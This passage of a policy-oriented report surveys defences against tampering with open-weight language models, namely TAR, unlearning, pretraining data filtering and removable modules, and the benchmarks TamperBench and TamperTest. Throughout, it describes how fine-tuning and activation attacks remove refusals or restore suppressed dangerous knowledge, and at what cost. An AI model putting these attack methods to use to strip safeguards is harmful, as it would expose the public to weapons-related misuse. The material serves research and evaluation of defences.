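L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, θ′ is the model after the simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in θ′. TAR's simulated attack lasts 64 steps. The objective doesn't cover longer attacks, so the developer can only hope that the protection extends to them.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that training a model with TAR against simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps gave consistent protection for about 500 steps, and that longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant by using more computing, but the gain is small for the computing required. A TAR model went through 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps in total, to hold reliably for 500. The developer also has to choose the length of the simulated attacks before release,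 and an attacker who has the finished model can then decide how long to train.

Zloczower and colleagues predicted that this kind of protection would wear off as fine-tuning continued. They applied six of the fifteen defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran one plain attack at three step sizes, which gave 72 runs with a defence in place. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points in each run. The attack stayed the same and did not exploit any defence's particular weaknesses, so only the amount of training varied within a run.

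In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The average rise was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022. With Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528. All that training had made practically no difference. The other models gave more varied results, as four runs at the largest step size show:

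| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

In the first run, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. The second defence, CTRAP, is supposed to make the model collapse, but the attacker's model lost only a little ability. In the third run the defence arguably worked, because the model then performed at roughly the level of guessing. The last run is the real exception, because the defence held both there and at the other two step sizes. But the protected Zephyr started with a general-ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected model, so the developer would have given up a good part of the model's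 general ability to get that result.

### A limit in principle, or of present methods?

The experiments covered six current defences on small models, with one random setting and one set of harmful examples. They did not include TAR, nor RepNoise or any other defence that scrambles activations. The argument that TAR erodes in the same way is based on its design and on the unstable results at 1,000 steps. Zloczower and colleagues say that a longer attack might have defeated the one defence that held.

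Their broader argument, which sounds more like a limit in principle, is that a developer prepares for a finite attacker, nothing enforces the protection after release, and enough training will move any model out of the region the defence covers. But this argument is based on how the fifteen methods are built, and it doesn't prove that every possible method would fail. It also leaves open how much training is enough, which a pledge depends on.

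Someone with enough money can ignore the published weights and train a similar model from scratch, without safeguards. No defence can prevent this, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from the start. It also means that a defence can't make a model tamper-proof, though it might make tampering very expensive, up to about the cost of training a new model.

Removing safeguards today costs far less than that ceiling. At the price per operation that Volkov paid to remove the safeguards from a 70B model, the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk would cost about $9 million. The EU code assumes that thieves of unreleased weights have a budget of €1 million. For safeguards to withstand that budget, removing them from a model at the threshold would have to cost roughly a tenth as much as pretraining the model, or a hundredth for a model trained with ten times the compute.

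TAR falls far short of that. If each of the attack's 500 steps covers 64 examples of 500 text fragments, the attack processes 16 million fragments in total. Pretraining covers trillions, and even one trillion is more than 60,000 times as much. A better method may close some of this gap, since the argument from May 2026 doesn't rule out a defence that lasts a thousand times longer than TAR. So far nobody has shown one, and the results for newer defences give little sign of steady progress towards it. Researchers have also tested the defences in different ways, which makes progress hard to measure without common tests such as TamperBench.

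### What honest users lose

Even a lasting defence would have to let users like the clinic adapt the model, and a safeguard can distinguish their fine-tuning from an attacker's only by the content of the training examples.

Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether honest fine-tuning still works by training two TAR models on economics texts. The model with the biology safeguard improved from 59.7 to 64.7 percent on economics questions, and its score on the forbidden biology questions rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. The one with the chemistry safeguard improved from 58.6 to 62.8 percent and regained no forbidden knowledge. So TAR doesn't freeze a model, and a bank or a law firm could probably adapt one without much trouble. (It would still be starting from a weaker model. The ordinary Llama 3 would have been better at most things before any fine-tuning.)

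Customers whose work is close to the forbidden subject are a harder case than those fine-tuning on economics, which has little to do with biology. When TAR resists an attack, the model's general ability also drops, and Tamirisa and colleagues say the same could happen to an honest user's model if the training data contains some of the forbidden material. They consider the damage acceptable in an attacker's model, since keeping it useful is the attacker's problem. But they admit that honest users would have to make sure their data contained none of that material, which could make the method harder to use.

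The objective allows this because the half that preserves ordinary ability applies to θ, the released weights, and not to attack(θ), the weights after further training. Adding a term for ability after legitimate fine-tuning seems a natural next step, and Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work should try to keep general ability high after an attack. That would help the clinic, but it would also help attackers, who want the model to still be capable after they fine-tune it.

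Some users would notice TAR's drawbacks even without fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that the second TAR model, which no longer revealed its knowledge when they changed the question format, had become far too sensitive to harmless biology questions. They also tested TAR on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had, and found a notable drop in general ability. The model even answered some harmful requests that the original Llama 3 would have refused. Suppressing one kind of dangerous knowledge had apparently weakened the model's refusals of other harmful requests. A developer who used TAR to keep a promise about biological weapons would therefore need to check that it hadn't made the model less safe in other areas.

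Qi and colleagues think defences like these could still be useful for stopping ordinary customers from weakening a model's safeguards by accident. A clinic, for example, isn't trying to remove the safeguards, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker might be good enough for it. But a model protected with RepNoise went back to answering many harmful questions after fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples. Still, preventing accidents is a more realistic goal than stopping attackers, and it wouldn't require a safeguard to hold every time.

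Customers whose work overlaps with dangerous topics have the most to lose from a stronger defence. A hospital laboratory might want to fine-tune a model on its reports about infections, and a vaccine company on its papers about viruses. If the model had a TAR-like safeguard on biology, their training could fail or produce a worse model, and they might never find out why. They could ask the developer for a version without the safeguard, but they would have to prove who they are and accept some supervision, much as they would with a hosted model.

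## Deep Ignorance: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training and TAR both leave dangerous knowledge in the published weights and are meant to keep people from using it. A developer could instead publish a model that doesn't have the knowledge. Anyone who removed its refusals would get a model that answers questions about biological weapons incorrectly.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the data before pretraining or by unlearning afterward. Early work focused mostly on unlearning, partly because it costs far less than pretraining a model again, but filtering has since produced much better results.

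### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Most of this research relies on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues also used for TAR. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts wrote questions that track knowledge of weapons without teaching it. They asked about things that come before the dangerous knowledge, lie close to it or form one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

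Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public test because they considered them too sensitive, and used them privately as a check. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public test tracks the more dangerous knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a weapon maker would need to know, but a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

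The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU uses two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one of ordinary writing. It adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

‖h_θ(x_forget) − target‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

The activations h_θ and h₀ are as in the formula for TAR, except that h₀ comes from the model before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a target that is useless for answering questions. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term.

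RMU looked effective at first. It reduced the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by only one point. An earlier version of the method also resisted an automated jailbreak. The attack got answers out of the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, that version also removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

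Li and colleagues, however, proposed unlearning for closed models. A company would make the model unlearn the dangerous knowledge before serving it, and could repeat the process after a customer had fine-tuned the model. An open-weight developer can't repeat it on copies that others have fine-tuned.

### Suppressed knowledge comes back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether RMU removes knowledge or only obscures it. They fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr on ten harmless examples with none of the tested knowledge, and most of its biology score came back. They repeated the test with a second unlearning method, NPO, and with a Zephyr model they had trained to refuse questions on these subjects.

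| Training given to Zephyr | Biology score | Biology score after ten harmless examples | General knowledge before the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 49.7 |

Ten examples that aren't about virology can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was harder to undo but lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. Training on 1,000 harmless examples restored the virology score for all three methods.

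The row for refusal training also shows that a low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Deep Ignorance counted whichever of the four answers the model rated most likely, so the model couldn't lower its score by declining to answer. Refusal training still lowered the score almost to the level of guessing without removing the knowledge.

Experiments that fine-tune an unlearned model on the forbidden subject might be teaching it the facts afresh rather than recovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They collected facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and asked about the other 157. If the model could answer those too, it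 must have kept them.

Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning has really removed it, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct. In symbols, where Y is the correct answer and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it from how much came back:

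recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with each of the three methods tested, including RMU. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone scores 25 percent on four-choice questions. If the original model scored 70 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 61.6 percent, and the model would still have regained about 81 percent of its lead over guessing.

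Deeb and Roger also noticed that unlearning looks more durable when researchers first fine-tune a model on invented facts and then have it unlearn them. Such tests may overstate a method's durability, because the dangerous facts in a real model come from pretraining.

Other methods have the same weakness. According to Łucki and colleagues, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che and colleagues, examined eight techniques for removing capabilities and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. The paper's fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models ran for only 1 to 50 steps.

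These methods suppress knowledge by changing how the model responds to a question, but they leave most of the answer in the weights. If a method removed the knowledge, the model would take about as long to relearn it as a model that had never seen it. Łucki and colleagues describe perfect unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained without the material. The most direct way to get such a model is to leave the material out of the training data.

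### Filtering 550 billion tokens

Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data as impractical in 2024 because the datasets are so large. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford showed in *Deep Ignorance* that the filtering itself takes little compute. They argue on EleutherAI's blog that most earlier work had tried to adapt techniques developed for hosted models to open-weight ones.

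O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. First, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers related to WMDP's biology questions, and a program searched every document in the training data for those terms. The program kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was nearly 92 percent of the pretraining data. The rest could go to a second stage, in which a small language model judged whether a document was really about the dangerous subject or only mentioned pathogens in passing. They had trained this model on about 198,000 labelled documents.

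The whole filtering process took a day and a half on 80 processors. The second stage, which required the most computing, used about 0.83 percent as much as training a model. A company that can afford to pretrain a model can also afford to filter the data, and would have trouble claiming under an obligation of means that the cost was unreasonable.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For the two main filtered models, they removed every pretraining document that the word search had flagged, about one in twelve, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The two models differed in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised material. For one, the researchers again removed every flagged document. For the other, they kept almost half of the flagged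 documents because the second stage of filtering had cleared them.

Many of the discarded documents were therefore probably harmless, as Casper and colleagues also point out. A model trained without one document in twelve because of a word list may lack some ordinary medical and biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this could affect a model in ways standard tests don't reveal, though they consider better filtering a solvable engineering problem.

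### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues had to revise WMDP's biology questions before testing the models, because someone who knows no biology can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. This flaw also complicates the earlier unlearning results, since part of a recovered score could reflect skill at taking tests. One revised version has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Another has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the choices side by side. The researchers instead measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, which makes tricks like choosing the longest answer much harder.

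The filtered models did no better than guessing on the version without visible choices. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

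The researchers expected that teaching the model false biology would work even better than filtering alone, so they had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors in them and added the results to the training data. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at taking these tests.

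These models were small and basic by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original WMDP biology test, and they gave none of the models the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/440 of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

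### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The most important result for a pledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore the filtered knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on the same papers that had supplied the key terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than any model protected after pretraining, and Deep Ignorance reports a more than tenfold improvement. TAR held reliably for about 500 steps, though a step in one study can be much bigger than a step in another.

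Deep Ignorance also tested equally long fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, to imitate a customer with no interest in weapons. Circuit breaking soon stopped working. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions didn't change, since Wikipedia text couldn't bring back knowledge the models had never had. The clinic could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its discharge notes without accidentally weakening this safeguard, whereas the same fine-tuning might weaken refusal training.

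The vaccine company would also be better off with a filtered model than with TAR. A filtered model starts with less knowledge of virology, but nothing in it resists further training, so the company could fine-tune it on its own papers in the ordinary way. An attacker could fine-tune it too, so the safeguard depends on the attacker having less material to train it on.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining data. They think the main obstacle may be good training material, which takes expertise to collect and could cost more than the computing. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent collecting this material relates to the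 results.

Another weakness is that the filter, the test and the attack all draw on the same papers. This makes the attack severe, because it gives the model the test's source material, but it also favours the filter. O'Brien and colleagues knew which knowledge the test would cover and built their word list from it. A company worried about real weapons would have to decide for itself what counts as dangerous, and could easily leave something out.

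One kind of tampering, attacks on the models' activations, raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the version without visible choices, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it mostly improved test-taking. They also say that their attacks set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Filtering combined with circuit breaking did best overall.

### When someone supplies the missing document

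O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers to measure how well a filtered model uses information in its prompt. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial to answer with the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt.

A user could paste in the text, or the model could fetch it with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped because it also made the models worse at using biology they had just been given. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then also gave it the summary, no defence or combination of defences worked.

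How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the same paper without the model. If one paper contains the whole answer, the model saves the attacker a few minutes. The danger is greater if the answer is spread over fifty papers that the model can find and understand but the attacker can't. The test didn't measure that case, because each question came with the one summary that answered it.

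The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the papers it removed. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because users decide what to connect to their own copies.

Filtering also does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge. Two research teams removed toxic text from training data and found that their models, after safety training, sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues explain that writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request is a tendency a model can pick up from almost any text, whereas the facts of virology come from a small set of documents. If they are right, Meta may have had good reason to leave toxic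 text in Llama 2's training data. Filtering also won't, in that case, help a company keep a promise that its model will refuse harmful requests, though it could help with a promise that the model can't assist with a particular kind of weapon.

### Distillation and removable modules

The drawback for a developer of training a model without the dangerous material is that every user gets the same model with less knowledge. Researchers have looked for ways to get a similar effect more flexibly, or from a model that already exists.

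One way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a new model is to apply unlearning to an existing model and then distil it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a student model starts from random weights and learns to imitate the outputs of the unlearned teacher. The student has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its outputs. The experiments concerned languages and arithmetic rather than biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the models had at most 500 million parameters and the fine-tuning attacks lasted no more than 500 steps. Each student also needed as many training steps as pretraining had taken, so the method saves little compute for a company starting from scratch. It makes more sense for one that already plans to distil a large model into smaller ones.

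Other researchers confine the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) described an early version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM is the research on separable modules that Amodei mentioned in his Anthropic post of July 2026.

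GRAM adds a group of extra units to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text as usual. When it trains on a virology text, it uses all its general knowledge to predict the next token, but the resulting adjustments go mainly or entirely to the virology units, so knowledge of virology collects there. Deleting those units leaves roughly the model that the developer would have got by filtering virology out of the training data. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible models, because the developer can keep or delete each subject's units separately.

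Roland and colleagues measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text on a subject. They compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict equally well / its full training

A ratio of 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training. In an 800-million-parameter model, deleting a module lowered the ratio for its subject nearly as much as filtering did, while the ratio for general text stayed near 1. GRAM and filtering both remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forbidden material, but a model that had only undergone unlearning recovered almost completely.

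They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Once the module was removed, larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on virology. In absolute terms, however, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at predicting the virology text they weren't supposed to know.

GRAM may even work better than filtering when the labels are incomplete, as they would be in practice. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the filter let unlabelled virology through as ordinary text, and the model learned it. With GRAM, all the modules stay active on unlabelled text, so the virology units still learn much of the unlabelled virology, and the developer removes that knowledge by deleting those units.

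This approach is attractive to an open-weight developer because one training run could produce both a public model and a restricted one. The company would publish the weights without the virology module and host the complete model for vaccine researchers whose identities it had checked. It would then have to guard the module as carefully as a closed developer guards its weights.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler method that does almost as well. They trained a model on filtered data, then used low-rank adaptation to put each missing subject into a separate add-on. Each add-on worked well on its own, but they interfered with one another when several were active.

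This result should also slightly worry developers who release open weights. Each sensitive subject made up only about 40 million tokens of the data, yet with the right add-on the filtered model predicted text on that subject at least as well as a model that had seen it in pretraining. Someone with a similar collection of text could presumably make and share such an add-on for a published model, as people already share files that remove refusals. O'Brien's models resisted training on far more text, but they were larger and were tested on answering questions rather than predicting text, so the two results don't establish how much material an attacker needs. Both suggest that filtering protects a model only while good material on the subject is hard to get.

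GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used it in its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at the size of the leading models or on practical tasks, and Roland and colleagues list training such a model to follow instructions as an open question.

### Filtering in the largest models

Several leading companies say they filter dangerous material out of their pretraining data. Anthropic, for instance, mentions earlier work removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result.

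The public evidence on large open-weight models is more limited and less favourable. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and others which found that the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They also cite work suggesting that filtering holds up when it covers an entire field of science but not a narrow topic, possibly because a model can piece together a narrow topic from related material.

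That could become a bigger problem as models improve. Language models can infer facts that no single document states, and a larger model learns more from each document the filter misses, so Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need much stricter filtering. The results from Roland's seven models suggest that filtering keeps its relative effect up to 5 billion parameters, but many models that companies now publish are a hundred times larger. Mistakes are also expensive at that size, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and must then either start again or release the model anyway.

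A list of everything a filter removed would help outsiders check the filter, but it would also show someone who wanted to build a weapon what to read. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered documents. Low test scores alone wouldn't be enough for an auditor either, because refusal training can also lower a WMDP score.

### Why biology is easier than hacking

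Nearly all the encouraging results concern biology. Much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon is specific facts about particular organisms and laboratory methods, which appear in a limited number of papers. Most users never ask about these facts, so a developer can leave the papers out of the training data and still sell a model that is good at writing letters, summarising contracts and programming.

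To break into a program, by contrast, a model has to read code, work out how it behaves and find the programmer's mistakes. Fixing those mistakes takes the same skills. If a developer filtered out everything that teaches these skills, the model would be a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things people buy models for.

Li and colleagues had already warned in their WMDP paper on unlearning that removing knowledge of cybersecurity could harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved security staff the full one, which works only if the company hosts the full model. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

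The evidence on cybersecurity is also weaker. Zephyr scored only 42.9 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before any unlearning, so it had little knowledge to lose. Łucki and colleagues left those questions out of their main results because the small gap made the numbers unstable. Deleting the cybersecurity module from Roland and colleagues' model made it worse at predicting text about cybersecurity, but they didn't test whether it could still find a flaw in a program. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, and Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether offensive hacking can be separated from defensive security.

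The difficulty is clearer with recent models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The training data contained no descriptions of those vulnerabilities for a filter to remove, so the model must have found them with general skills.

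The contrast has exceptions. Some attack techniques are obscure enough to filter, and a model that reasons well enough might one day work out some dangerous biology from an ordinary textbook. For now, filtering works best in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have the greatest advantage over defenders. That makes it more useful than a method that worked equally well on everything except biology.

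Thinking Machines' business depends on customers fine-tuning open-weight models, so it would benefit commercially if the problem were solved. On 31 July 2026 it said it was particularly interested in whether data filtering or later training could reduce dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge". It called this "an active research question rather than an established solution". The quoted description of those capabilities fits biology better than hacking. A company could leave virology papers out of its next model's training data for a small fraction of the training cost, but it would still have to decide whether to publish a model that can find flaws in other people's software.

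## TamperBench: common tests, and what a compliance test would need

A company that wants the EU's AI Office to accept a safeguard as "sufficiently robust" needs evidence that others can check and compare. For years, researchers had no common test that could provide such evidence.

### Thousands claimed, hundreds confirmed

Researchers who proposed a defence usually chose their own attacks, harmful questions and measure of whether the model was still useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how little these choices overlapped. Vaccine's developers, whose defence Zloczower and colleagues later wore down, measured harm with the BeaverTails dataset, and usefulness partly by having the model sort film reviews into positive and negative. The developers of latent adversarial training (LAT) used different harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. If both teams report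 a large improvement, readers cannot tell from the papers which defence is better.

Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result that outside testers confirmed was around several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the figure lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

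Part of this gap may come from the units, since 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps in batches of 8 but only about 156 in batches of 64. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper and give the claims in steps, which makes the gap look wider. But the units don't explain the whole gap, because TAR's developers originally claimed thousands of steps and had to reduce the claim to hundreds.

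This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team tends to test a defence against the attacks it had in mind while building it. Outside testers start from the finished defence and look for whatever the team missed, as an attacker would.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench is a free toolkit that runs the same attacks and measurements on any open-weight model. A team from the University of Waterloo, the research group FAR.AI and several other institutions released it in February 2026, with Casper among the authors. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attack, including the published TAR model.

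Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate a customer who fine-tunes on harmless data, as the clinic does. Six are deliberate attempts to remove refusals by fine-tuning, and one interferes with the model's activations while it runs. An attack's success depends on its settings, and the best settings differ from model to model, so Hossain and colleagues ran a search of 40 trials for each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in total. They report the most harmful result for each pair.

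They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an existing test in which a language model judges each answer. The judge records whether the model refused (1 if it did, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer was, each from 1 to 5. These combine into a score from 0 to 1:

harmfulness = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

After the malicious attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 8B refused 10 percent of requests on average, and its answers averaged 4.82 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Its score is therefore 0.90 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8, or about 0.85. A high score means that the model has mostly stopped refusing and its answers sound competent, but the instructions may not work, because the judge doesn't check whether they are correct.

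An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that had scored 45 percent had to keep at least 40.5 percent. Without this cap, a search for the most harmful settings tends to select attacks that badly damage the model's general ability. In one attack without the cap, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores roughly 10 percent. It answered harmful requests, but its answers would have been little use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues concede that an attacker may not always need to preserve general ability, so the cap is a practical choice and not part of what makes an attack successful.

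Even with the cap, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the five with defences. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the smallest models scored lower, mainly because their answers were worse. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the one with 8 billion parameters.

The six malicious kinds of fine-tuning had surprisingly similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so if a developer blocked the most effective one, several others would still work nearly as well. Harmless fine-tuning also did damage, raising the average score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B to 0.35.

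Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. Under the same kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, versus 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, versus 0.83. This is a small sample, but it doesn't suggest that refusals become harder to remove as models grow.

### What the defences added

TAR did best of the five defended models, with a worst score of 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. But before any attack it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary model scored about 45 percent. Some of this gap arose because TAR left out the letter of its chosen answer in 22 percent of its responses. When a language model graded the answers by their content, TAR's score rose only to 24 percent.

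The 10 percent cap doesn't catch damage from the defence itself, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one as released. If the defence has already ruined the model, an attacker has very little performance to preserve. A fair test would also have to compare the defended model with the ordinary one.

Scores also depend on the judge, so two laboratories could use the same attacks and questions and still disagree about whether a model passes. Hossain and colleagues rescored the answers with a different StrongREJECT judge, a small model that runs on the tester's own computer. With that judge, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76, which makes TAR look like a substantial defence.

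The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on two models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to under 10, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Hossain and colleagues used the settings from the original papers and suspect that CTRL's settings or training data may need changing, so some of these defences might do better if adjusted.

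TamperBench searched for the settings of Booster and a version of TAR that best defended against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used training data that was only 2 percent harmful. Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every version still reached at least 0.82. Booster could therefore be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and screens its customers' data, but it does almost nothing for one that publishes the weights.

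TamperBench has so far tested only defences that try to preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues say the toolkit could also evaluate models trained on filtered data, but they haven't done this.

### Scoring the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, offer a second common test, aimed at dangerous knowledge rather than refusals. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and measure it every 100, because a model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. At each point t they calculate

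resistance(t) = (1 − share correct on WMDP biology) × average score on general tests

and then take the area under this curve. Multiplying the two numbers means that a model scores well only if it lacks dangerous knowledge and is useful at the same time.

Of the eleven models tested, the TAR model scored lowest, at 0.145. Microsoft's small Phi-3 scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Llama 3 with LAT scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean anything with only 100 questions per test.

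TAR's average safety score of 0.917 is somewhat suspicious, because it implies that the model answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25. A model that does so much worse than guessing is probably failing to give answers in the required form, as Hossain and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. Bad formatting would then raise TAR's safety score on TamperTest and lower its ability score. TAR's low rank still seems right, since hardly anyone would want to use a model in that state.

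Neither TamperBench nor TamperTest settles how to weigh safety against usefulness. Of the defended models in TamperBench, TAR has the lowest worst-case harmfulness, but it has the lowest overall score in TamperTest. A regulator who named one of these tests in a rule would be choosing which of the two results to apply.

Both tests also concentrate on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that tampering without training raised the success rate of harmful requests against defended models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found substantial increases in harmful answers from defended models, and recommends testing for low-effort tampering as well as fine-tuning before release.

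### What it costs to overcome the best safeguard

An attacker cares about money, time and difficulty, which the number of steps doesn't measure directly. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resists thousands of steps, running them "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

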